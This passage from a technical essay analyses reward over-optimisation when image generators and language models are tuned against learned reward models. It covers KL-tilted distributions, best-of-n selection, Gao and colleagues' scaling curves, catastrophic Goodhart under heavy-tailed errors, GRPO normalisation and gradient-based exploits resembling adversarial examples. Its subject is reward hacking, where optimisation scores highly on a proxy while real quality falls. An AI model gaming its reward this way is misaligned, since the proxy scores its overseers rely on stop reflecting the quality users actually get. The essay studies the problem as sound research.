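where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. For any distribution p, substituting this formula shows that the training objective equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of p from p*. The first term is the same for every p, and the divergence is zero only when p and p* are identical, so nothing can beat p*.

Under the formula, training multiplies the odds between two pictures by e^((r₁ − r₂)/β). At β = 1, a one-point lead in the proxy multiplies a picture's odds against the other by 2.7, and a three-point lead multiplies them by 20. At β = 0.25, the same leads multiply the odds by 55 and about 163,000.

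An invented example shows the consequence. The reference model makes these pictures:

| Kind of picture | Probability | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 3 | −2 |

Tilting them with a weaker and weaker penalty gives:

| Penalty strength β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Mean proxy | Mean true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
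| No tuning | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 75.7% | 22.6% | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 44.2% | 35.9% | 19.8% | 0.95 | −0.04 | 1.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 96.3% | 2.92 | −1.89 | 6.55 |

At β = 1, tuning mostly replaces ordinary pictures with good ones. As β falls, the proxy rises throughout, but the mean true value peaks at about 0.20 near β = 0.8 and drops below its starting level near β = 0.56. At β = 0.25, nearly every picture is an exploit.

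This proxy has a correlation of 0.87 with the true value on the reference model's own pictures, so a developer who tested it there would think it excellent.

Independent Gaussian noise doesn't make stronger selection harmful. If the proxy reward r is the true value V plus an error X, then e^(r/β) is e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). When V and X are independent, the first factor improves the true value exactly as much as a perfect reward would at the same β, while the second moves the model further from the reference for no benefit. In the example, the error depends on the true value, because the proxy is wrong only on the worst pictures, by 5 points.

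Real training reaches the tilted distribution only approximately. Bhatnagar tested one consequence of the tilted distribution on a generator tuned with reinforcement learning. If training had made the pictures that the reward favours more likely by a fixed factor, the odds of a correct picture should have risen by a similar factor for every prompt. The odds rose about sixfold on average, but the increase varied widely between prompts, and chance could not explain 69% of that variation. Applying a single factor to every prompt gave a predicted accuracy of 61.5%, but the tuned generator reached 68.0%.

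### The same pictures under best-of-n

Keeping the best of n pictures changes the distribution of outputs without any training, and its KL divergence has an exact formula. Give each picture a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference model's pictures that score lower. A single picture is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n has probability density n · u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the winning pictures gives

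KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is 1.84 nats for n = 16, 3.17 for n = 64 and 4.55 for n = 256. Generating 16 times as many pictures, from 16 to 256, therefore adds only 2.7 nats. The formula assumes that no two pictures tie, and ties make the divergence smaller.

Applied to the invented pictures, with ties broken at random, best-of-n gives:

| n | Chance of picking an exploit | Mean proxy | Mean true value |
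|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 1.45 | 0.32 |

The true value again rises and then falls, but it peaks much higher than under the KL penalty. With the ties in this example, best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.42 nats and a true value of 0.77, while the tilted model at β = 0.5 has a similar divergence of 1.20 nats but a true value of −0.04. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so an exploit that scores 3 is no more likely to be chosen than if it scored 1.1 and ranked the same. The tilted distribution achieves the highest mean proxy possible for its divergence, and here making exploits common raises the mean proxy with the least divergence.

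For best-of-n, the average true value at each rank u determines the whole curve of expected true value against n. Khalaf and colleagues prove that this curve changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but this is too general. If the true value goes up and down several times along the ranking, the curve can change direction several times too. The result holds when the true value has a single peak along the ranking, as in the example above.

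### Four ways a proxy can fail under pressure

Gao and colleagues sort these effects with a taxonomy of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the proxy is a noisy measure of true quality. Selecting for high proxy scores partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score, so the true gain is smaller than the proxy gain.

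*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection picks outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may score a rambling answer highly even though the extra length no longer helps. Similarly, an image reward model could score garishly saturated pictures too highly if people preferred the more vivid picture in most training pairs and none of the pairs included a garish one.

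In *causal* Goodhart, a feature is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. Photographers who blur the background may also tend to compose their pictures carefully, so a network trained on their work may learn to reward blur. Adding blur to a badly composed picture then raises the score without improving the composition.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a model that actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to do this, and they warn that the curves they measured may not hold for models that can.

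Gao et al. (2022) expect extremal effects to cause most of the decline. Regressional effects from Gaussian noise shrink the gain but leave it positive, and causal effects should look much like regressional ones in their measurements.

### The curve measured on language models

Drawing the whole curve requires the true value at many levels of optimisation, and asking people each time is expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a *gold reward*, a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. On these labels they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised the language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score along the way. They set the average score of the starting model to 0 and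 the variance of the gold score to 1.

They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves like an ordinary distance. The average gold score R followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

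In both, α and β are coefficients fitted to the measurements separately for each method. This β describes how quickly the gains wear off. It is not the penalty strength in the tilted distribution, although both papers use the letter β.

The peaks follow from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). The gold score returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the location of the maximum, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. The score returns to zero at e times the distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence, of the peak. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this second curve can't be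 right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

If the best-of-n curve has α = 1 and β = 0.2 (invented values), it peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples. If a better reward model halves β, the peak moves to 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples to reach. So with a good enough reward model, best-of-n may never reach the decline.

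Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. It then predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they had already seen.

The curve is an average over many questions, and single questions can look quite different. One question was what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the highest proxy score was 0.90, for an answer about a tornado with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it went to an answer about a pothole, and the gold score was back up to 0.55.

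#### What moved the peak

Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so optimisation could go further before it did harm. More preference data generally helped too, although the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

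A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from tuning than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The comparison covered only these two sizes.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference model in KL divergence than best-of-n did, both to reach the peak gold score and to go past it. We can't use KL divergence to judge which of two methods has optimised harder, because a tuned model can drift far from the reference in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

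Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy score than runs without one, but no higher gold score. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. If this held everywhere, a developer could drop the penalty and save checkpoints instead. However, they caution that the result may depend heavily on their training settings. Their algorithm also limits how far the model moves from its own recent versions, so even the runs without a penalty were partly constrained. In Liu and colleagues' image experiments, described earlier, the penalty played a larger role.

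Collecting new human feedback during training should help, according to the same formula. Suppose developers train a new reward model k times and cover a distance of d/k with each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

R = d (α − β ln d + β ln k)

The gain of k rounds over a single round is β · d · ln k. It comes from resetting the part of the curve that β describes, so the losses from simple noise remain. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but didn't test it, and it can't hold for very large k, because each round would then fall in the region near the start where the curve fails.

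The design measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. Real raters add another gap, between the choices they make and what they want. The proxies may also resemble the gold model more than they would resemble people, since Gao and colleagues built them all on the same GPT-3 architecture.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to language models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A simple quadratic in d fitted the data about as well.

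### How far a given amount of preference data can go

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence, they argue that the attainable gain grows as

√(min(ln M, K))

They model the gold rewards of possible answers as independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ, and assume that any given answer suits a particular prompt with probability p. From this they prove that no method can gain more than the smaller of σ√(2K) and σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

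The first limit comes from a standard inequality. When a distribution moves by K nats, the new average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f. Taking f to be t times the reward's deviation from its mean gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Best-of-n comes close to this limit when the scorer is perfect. With σ = 1, the best of 16 gains 1.77 against a limit of 1.92, and the best of 256 gains 2.83 against a limit of 3.02.

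The second limit comes from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data give no information about any others, so choosing an answer outside this set gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt at hand. Even someone who knew their exact rewards could do no better than choose the best one, and the expected maximum of that many Gaussian rewards grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

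To show that this growth is achievable, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The gain from this ranking follows the same law, with √M in place of M. Since ln √M is half of ln M, the two bounds differ by a factor of about √2 when M and K are large.

The experiment used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, using best-of-n at many values of n, and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M), where M is the number of training comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak across ten training-set sizes, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

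A curve in plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic forms are hard to tell apart for the smallest proxy. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) was more clearly the better fit. When Aouad and colleagues added realistic label noise, which changed about a third of the labels, the fit fell to between 95% and 96%. Their experiment also used the best n for each proxy, so it tested how the peak depends on data, not the complete formula with a binding limit on K.

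The practical advice is to set K close to ln(pM). A smaller K misses possible gains, and a larger one adds risk without any further gain that the data can support. Because the limit is logarithmic, ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only 2.3 nats. HPSv3's 1.17 million comparisons would allow about 2.1 nats more than ImageReward's 137,000, which would raise the limit on the gain by 8% if p = 1, or by 18% if p = 0.001. These figures only illustrate the formula, because nobody knows p for image prompts and the two reward models differ in much more than their amount of data.

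I think the theorem better explains why the true reward stops rising than why it falls. The proof uses the best possible estimate from the comparisons as its proxy, so the expected true reward always equals the expected proxy reward. Going past ln(pM) would then neither raise nor lower the expected true reward. Trained networks do worse because they can give confident high scores to outputs that their data gave no information about.

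### When a KL limit gives no protection

A limit on KL divergence protects quality only if large gains in the proxy require large changes in the model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this condition can fail when the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose the chance that the proxy reward's error exceeds x is 1/x², for x of at least 1. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million outputs. A tuned model that produces them once in 1,000 outputs raises the mean proxy reward by about 20, yet its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.01 nats. A model that instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs also raises the mean by about 20, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. The other 99,999 outputs in 100,000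 are distributed as before, so the average true value hardly changes.

Kwa and colleagues prove in general that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a tuned model can have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward with a KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, because the tuned model is no better than the original.

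With an exponential tail, e^(−x), the same trick requires a large KL divergence. Making errors above 10,000 appear once in 1,000 outputs would take about 10 nats and raise the average proxy reward by only about 10. Kwa and colleagues show that, for light-tailed rewards in general, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in the proxy. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

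They find a similar contrast without KL divergence, by keeping only outputs that score above a threshold and raising that threshold. With independent heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score almost always comes from one extreme error, so the average true value of the remaining outputs returns to that of the original model. The average true value keeps rising if the errors are sufficiently light-tailed.

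The heavy-tail theorem proves that such models exist, but it doesn't prove that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the proxy and the divergence. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a set value, because once the mean proxy is large, such training can raise it more by making rare errors more extreme than by improving ordinary outputs.

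In tests of two language reward models for heavy tails, the scores mostly looked close to Gaussian. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards also turned up little. The best sequence was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a stronger one might find something worse.

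A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed case. The OCR formula, the probability of a "Yes" and the cosine behind the CLIP score all have fixed maximum values. Preference networks such as ImageReward and HPSv3 output numbers with no built-in maximum, so their tails are worth checking. A bounded reward can still lead to ordinary over-optimisation. In the invented example, the exploits take over even though no score is above 3.

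Stronger selection can also fail when errors have light tails, if the errors depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward that is exact for outputs of very high or very low value, and has Gaussian noise for those in the middle. Although the noise averages to zero at every level of value, the highest scores go to middling outputs with large positive noise, so stronger selection keeps choosing these over the best outputs. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence of this general kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw a decline even though reward models appear to have light tails. They add that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavier-tailed errors than the two they tested.

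### What image generators show so far

The fitted curves all come from language models, and nobody appears to have published an equivalent fit for an image generator. Such a fit is technically feasible for best-of-n, because its KL formula depends only on the ranks of the scores and so applies to images unchanged. A large preference model could serve as the gold reward.

The closest results for image models plot quality but don't fit a formula to it. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) tracks how well pictures match their prompts, and how varied they are, as training raises an aesthetic score. With two older methods that follow the gradient of the reward, both measures fell sharply at high aesthetic scores. The plots use the reward as the horizontal axis, so they can't be used to estimate α and β in Gao and colleagues' formulas.

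In Bhatnagar's best-of-n experiment, accuracy with the vision-language picker was still rising slightly at n = 32, or about 2.5 nats, but accuracy here measures only whether the picture contains what the prompt asked for. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned generators and found over-optimisation particularly with reward models that agreed poorly with human judgement, as expected if weaker scorers have a larger β for pictures as well.

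## How each optimisation method finds the flaws

Best-of-n can only pick from pictures that the reference model already makes. Training changes the generator, and the main training methods differ in how much information they take from the scorer. Reward-weighted fine-tuning uses the scores of a fixed set of pictures. Policy-gradient training keeps scoring new pictures as the model changes. Direct reward backpropagation also uses the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel. Direct preference training has no separate scorer and learns directly from human choices.

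### Reward-weighted fine-tuning

This method is ordinary supervised training with weights. The developer generates pictures with the reference model, scores them, and trains the generator to reproduce them, with high-scoring pictures counting for more. Fan and colleagues write the loss as

loss = −average of r(x, c) · ln p(x | c), over pictures x from the reference model

In practice, training multiplies each picture's denoising error by its reward, because ln p(x | c) is unknown for a diffusion model.

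If no reward is negative and the generator can fit the data exactly, the loss is lowest when each picture's probability is proportional to p_ref(x) · r(x). This is much gentler than the exponential reweighting of the tilted distribution. With the invented generator from the previous section, reward weighting would produce 97.1% good pictures and 2.9% exploits, for a mean true value of 0.91, whereas tilting at β = 0.25 produced almost only exploits.

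The exploit also has to be in the data. Fan and colleagues point out that this objective only imitates good examples, all of which the reference model could already produce. If one picture in 1,000 is an exploit, a set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

The drawback of reward weighting is its small gain in reward. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with several methods, using 1.5 million prompts from real users. Reward weighting raised the average ImageReward score from 0.170 to 0.438 and took 33.8 hours on 128 GPUs, longer than any other method they tried.

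In each round of RAFT, a related method, the latest model generates new pictures and trains on the highest-scoring ones. Zhang and colleagues kept one picture in 24. If each round kept the best of 24 for a prompt and the model learned to reproduce the winners exactly, two rounds would equal best-of-576 on the reference model, and three rounds would equal best-of-13,824. A rare exploit would therefore quickly become common. In their experiment the training diverged, and people ranked its pictures last. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since each round has only the variety that the latest model still produces.

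### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods score new pictures from the current model and change the probability of the denoising steps that led to them. DDPO, the algorithm of Black and colleagues, and DPOK, from Fan and colleagues, both build on a classic formula called REINFORCE:

gradient = average of r(x_0, c) · Σ ∇ ln p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

The sum runs over the denoising steps, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the network's weights. Each step draws from a Gaussian distribution, so following ∇ ln p moves the network's prediction towards the sample drawn. If the noise brightened the sky a little at one step and the finished picture scored well, the update shifts the network's prediction at that step towards a brighter sky.

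The formula uses only the value of the score, so the scorer can be anything that outputs a number, including an edit distance or a count of boxes. Training can't move towards a feature that never varies between samples, but it can reach an exploit gradually, so the model doesn't have to produce a complete one by chance. If slightly noisier pictures score slightly higher, the update makes the typical picture noisier. The next samples vary around that new level, and the next update raises it again. Repeated updates can lead to pictures that the reference model almost never produced.

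Raw scores make the updates erratic, so practical versions replace r with an *advantage*, which measures how far a picture's score is above or below the average. DDPO keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt. Zhang and colleagues had far too many prompts to do this, so they used the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch.

They also made several updates from each batch, with a safeguard called clipping. Let w be the probability of a step under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the batch, and let A be the advantage. Training maximises

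min(w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip replaces any w outside the range with the nearest end of it. For a good picture, raising w beyond 1 + ε brings no further gain. But the next batch comes from the updated model, so the permitted range moves along with training. Clipping shortens each stride without limiting the total distance, which is one reason DPOK and Flow-GRPO add a KL penalty.

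Generating the pictures takes the most compute in policy-gradient training. Each iteration in Zhang and colleagues' experiment used 2,048 pictures, with 50 denoising steps each, and training converged after about 1,000 iterations, or about two million pictures. DDPO had used at most 398 prompts, and DPOK trained a separate model for each prompt.

In May 2025, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO brought a newer policy-gradient method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from language models to flow-matching generators. According to Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, both add noise to the sampler. The method generates a group of pictures for each prompt and gives picture i the advantage

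A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

All the denoising steps that produce a picture get the same advantage. To save time, Liu and colleagues generate training pictures in 10 steps instead of the 40 they use after training, so the scorer rates rougher pictures than users will see.

### When a thousandth of a point counts in full

Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes any trace of how large the differences were. Suppose four pictures score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. Their mean is 0.3015 and their standard deviation is 0.00112, so the first advantage is −0.0015/0.00112, or −1.34. A group spread a hundred times wider gets exactly the same advantages:

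| Scores in the group | Standard deviation | Advantages, dividing by the group's deviation | Advantages, dividing by the deviation of both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300, 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 | 0.00112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.019, −0.006, 0.006, 0.019 |
| 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 | 0.112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.9, −0.6, 0.6, 1.9 |

If the pictures in the first group are equally good, the differences of thousandths between their scores are just errors in the reward model, but training gives them as much weight as real differences in quality in the second group. Purely random errors would cancel out over many groups. But a reward model tends to repeat its errors, so a slight bias towards high contrast, for example, would push the generator towards high contrast every time.

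The problem probably grows during training. Once nearly every picture for a prompt shows the right objects, the remaining differences in score come mostly from details that the developers did not mean to reward.

If the two groups form one batch and training divides by the batch's standard deviation, the narrow group's advantages shrink to about a hundredth of the wide group's, as the last column of the table shows. *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that Flow-GRPO's implementation divides by the batch-wide deviation, plus 0.0001. But Liu and colleagues print the group formula, and so do Deng and colleagues, who started from the official code. A printed formula is therefore weak evidence of which calculation a particular experiment used.

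Batch-wide scaling can't help when the scorer ranks pictures within a group by the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues studied a reward that uses no human feedback and is based on how accurately the generator removes noise added to its own picture. On training prompts, this reward ranked the more correct of two pictures higher in 55.0% of pairs for object prompts and 52.2% for lettering. Its correlation with visual complexity, measured by compressed file size, was much stronger, at −0.72 and −0.65. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on this reward, the pictures became simpler. The average file for the object prompts shrank from 334 to 213 KiB, while the GenEval score fell from 0.687 to 0.474 and text accuracy from 0.626 to 0.446.

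This happened even though the reward was slightly better than chance at picking the correct picture. I wouldn't treat the collapse as inevitable, because a model released by the reward's original developers shows no such fall in the same tests, even though the reported settings differ only in the type of GPU. Lee and colleagues were also promoting a replacement for this reward.

### Rewards for single steps

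Giving every denoising step the same advantage wastes information, because some steps helped the picture and others hurt it. DenseGRPO scores each step separately. From the unfinished picture x_t, it completes the denoising without any more random noise and scores the result, R_t. The reward for the step from x_t to x_{t−1} is then

ΔR_t = R_{t−1} − R_t

Over all the steps, these rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the picture that the starting noise alone would have given.

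Deng and colleagues compared this with Flow-GRPO on three rewards. The untuned model's DeQA rating was 4.07.

| Training reward | Reward reached, Flow-GRPO | Reward reached, DenseGRPO | DeQA, Flow-GRPO | DeQA, DenseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.95 | 0.97 | 4.01 | 3.83 |
| Text accuracy | 0.92 | 0.95 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| PickScore | 23.31 | 24.64 | 4.22 | 4.06 |

DenseGRPO reached a higher reward but a lower image quality rating every time. The comparison also included a cruder method, which divides the final reward among the steps according to how similar the intermediate pictures are. On GenEval and PickScore, its reward and DeQA rating were both between those of the other two methods.

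Deng and colleagues suggest that a more precise signal helps the model learn but may also make it easier to overfit the reward model. Group normalisation could add to the overfitting. Late steps change only fine detail, so their rewards differ little between pictures, and dividing by the small standard deviation makes these differences count as much as larger ones.

The evidence is suggestive at best. DenseGRPO also changes how much noise the sampler adds at each step, and its models moved slightly further from the reference model. In the PickScore run, the aesthetic and ImageReward scores rose. DeQA barely responds to malformed objects.

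Still, the observation matters because many researchers are working on finer rewards. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers in this line of research. Several of the methods it describes split the denoising path into branches and compare the outcomes to find which step was responsible for the result. One method, Euphonium, adds a reward model's gradient to the sampler itself, so it already uses more than the value of the score.

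### Following the reward model's own gradient

Most learned reward models are differentiable, so a developer can calculate how the score would change if any pixel changed slightly. Direct reward backpropagation passes this information back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights θ:

∂r/∂θ = (∂r/∂x_0) · (∂x_0/∂θ)

The first factor contains one number for every colour value in the picture. For a reward model that takes a 224 × 224 colour picture, that is 150,528 numbers, whereas a policy-gradient method would get a single score.

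The second factor is the expensive one. A general sampler computes

x_{t−1} = a_t · x_t + b_t · ε_θ(x_t, t) + c_t · ε

where ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise, ε is fresh noise and the other letters are fixed coefficients. The network's output at one step becomes part of its input at the next. An exact derivative therefore runs back through every network call, often 50 of them, and needs the intermediate values of each one in memory. It also multiplies many derivatives together, and the product can explode.

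The published methods avoid this in different ways, which Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set side by side:

| Method | Steps it trains |
|---|---|
| ReFL | One random step near the end, followed by a direct jump to an estimate of the finished picture |
| DRaFT | The last few steps, or only the last one |
| AlignProp | A random selection, mostly near the end |
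| DRTune | Several evenly spaced steps across the whole process |

Xu and colleagues introduced ReFL together with ImageReward, and DRaFT and AlignProp followed later in 2023. DRTune, Wu and colleagues' method, treats the network's input x_t as a constant when calculating derivatives, which leaves only the factor a_t between one step and the next. This stops the derivatives from exploding and makes early steps practical to train.

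The steps a method trains affect the kind of exploit it can find. Early steps settle the layout of a picture and late steps fill in the detail. When Wu and colleagues rewarded mirror symmetry, DRTune, which reaches the early steps, cut the asymmetry measure to 0.055, while the other methods all stayed above 0.72. Methods that train only the last steps should therefore find exploits mostly in texture. This fits the excessive detail with high-frequency noise that Zhang and colleagues saw with ReFL and DRaFT. A method that reaches the early steps could exploit layout as well, although Wu and colleagues found that DRTune's pictures often looked more natural.

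DRTune took only two hours on four GPUs to bring Stable Diffusion 1.5 to an average aesthetic score of 10.36, above the top of the predictor's intended range of 1 to 10. Wu and colleagues write that rewards from neural networks are "very likely to suffer from the reward-hacking problem", and that a picture can have a very high aesthetic score while its visual quality degenerates. When they tuned the larger Stable Diffusion XL, they stopped training early to avoid this.

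### The resemblance to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image altered very slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer. It is usually made by following the network's gradient with respect to the pixels, the same ∂r/∂x_0 that reward backpropagation uses.

A small calculation shows why this works so well. Let g_i be the derivative of the score with respect to colour value i. If no value may change by more than s, the best strategy is to move each one by s in whichever direction raises the score, for a gain of about

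s · Σ |g_i|

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, s is 1/255 (the smallest change an ordinary image file can store) and every derivative has a size of 0.001, an invented figure. With 150,528 values, the gain in score is 0.59. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the altered picture should win 64% of comparisons with the original, although nobody could see the difference. A random change of the same size would typically move the score by only 0.0015, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel.

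Unlike this recipe, reward backpropagation changes the generator's weights, which all prompts share. A pattern that fools the scorer on only one picture is therefore of little use, and training favours patterns that the generator can easily produce and that raise the score on many pictures, such as a texture or a style. The changes to the pictures also don't have to stay invisible, since thousands of small updates can add up.

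Policy-gradient updates also point, on average, in the direction that raises the expected score fastest, but less precisely. Fan and colleagues mention backpropagation through the sampler as an alternative, but they chose policy gradients because of memory and numerical stability. Policy gradients estimate the direction from a limited number of samples. Brightness, style and object size vary a lot between samples, so their effect on the score shows up quickly, whereas a particular pattern across 150,528 values almost never appears by chance. I therefore expect both methods to find broad exploits, and backpropagation to find fine-grained ones sooner.

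### Are gradient methods more prone to exploits?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that they are, and offer it as a hypothesis. They think ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because these methods have direct access to the reward model's gradients. Their comparison on ImageReward looks like good support at first:

| Method | Hours on 128 GPUs | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Human preference rank |
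|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| Policy gradient | 12.1 | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted | 33.8 | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | 8.4 | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | 6.9 | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | 5.5 (diverged) | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL reached by far the highest ImageReward score, so it may have ranked low only because it was optimised further. DRaFT is a better comparison because its ImageReward score is close to the policy-gradient model's, and people still ranked it below that model.

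Besides using a different gradient from DRaFT, the policy-gradient model also kept training on ordinary captioned pictures, from a set of 12 million that an aesthetic predictor had rated highly. DRaFT did not have this extra training. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from their model, the model was prone to grainy artefacts and looked less realistic. The extra data could explain much of the model's lead over DRaFT, but not its lead over ReFL, which used the same data.

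Later results don't support the idea that policy gradients are safe. The noisy shop signs came from policy-gradient training on edit distance, a reward with no usable gradient because it counts whole letters. Hong and colleagues' malformed objects also came from reinforcement learning, as did the near-identical pictures that Liu and colleagues obtained without a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues' own model lost variety too. They measured how unevenly generated people were spread across four skin-tone categories, from 0 for a perfectly even spread to 0.87 for everyone in one category. Policy-gradient training on ImageReward alone raised this score from 0.567 to 0.659.

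Gradient training can also improve a model. When Wu and colleagues stopped DRTune early, people preferred the tuned model's pictures to those of the untuned Stable Diffusion XL 69% of the time. The margin was smallest for photographs, which Wu and colleagues think may be due to bias in the reward model.

On this evidence, backpropagation reaches a high proxy reward with less computation, which leaves less time to notice the damage. It is still unclear whether it does more damage at the same reward. A fair test would use the same generator, reward model and extra training data for both methods, then have people compare pictures from checkpoints with equal proxy rewards.

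### Direct preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model. It starts from the tilted distribution, p*(x) = p_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z, and solves it for the reward:

r(x) = β · ln(p*(x) / p_ref(x)) + β · ln Z

Two pictures for the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. For a preferred picture A and a rejected picture B, the gap is

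h = β · [ln(p(A) / p_ref(A)) − ln(p(B) / p_ref(B))]

and the Bradley-Terry loss is ln(1 + e^−h). Training lowers this loss directly on recorded human choices. It generates no pictures and runs no scorer, which makes it much cheaper than reinforcement learning. Diffusion-DPO, the version for image generators, replaces the unknown probabilities with denoising errors. Its loss falls when the tuned network improves on the reference model more for the preferred picture than for the rejected one.

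Over-optimisation can happen even without a scorer, because the loss depends only on the gap, h. With β = 1, if training makes the preferred picture 2.7 times as likely and the rejected one 2.7 times less likely, then h is 2 and the loss is 0.13. If it makes both less likely, the preferred picture by a factor of 2.7 and the rejected one by a factor of 55, then h is 3 and the loss is 0.05. The second model has the lower loss, although it produces the preferred picture less often than before training and the lost probability has gone to pictures that nobody compared.

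*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes an extreme case with three possible answers. One rater prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody sees the third. The loss is equally low whether the model splits its output between the first two answers or puts almost all of it on the third. In a small simulation with a single recorded preference, DPO and two related methods all shifted substantial probability to options that the data didn't cover.

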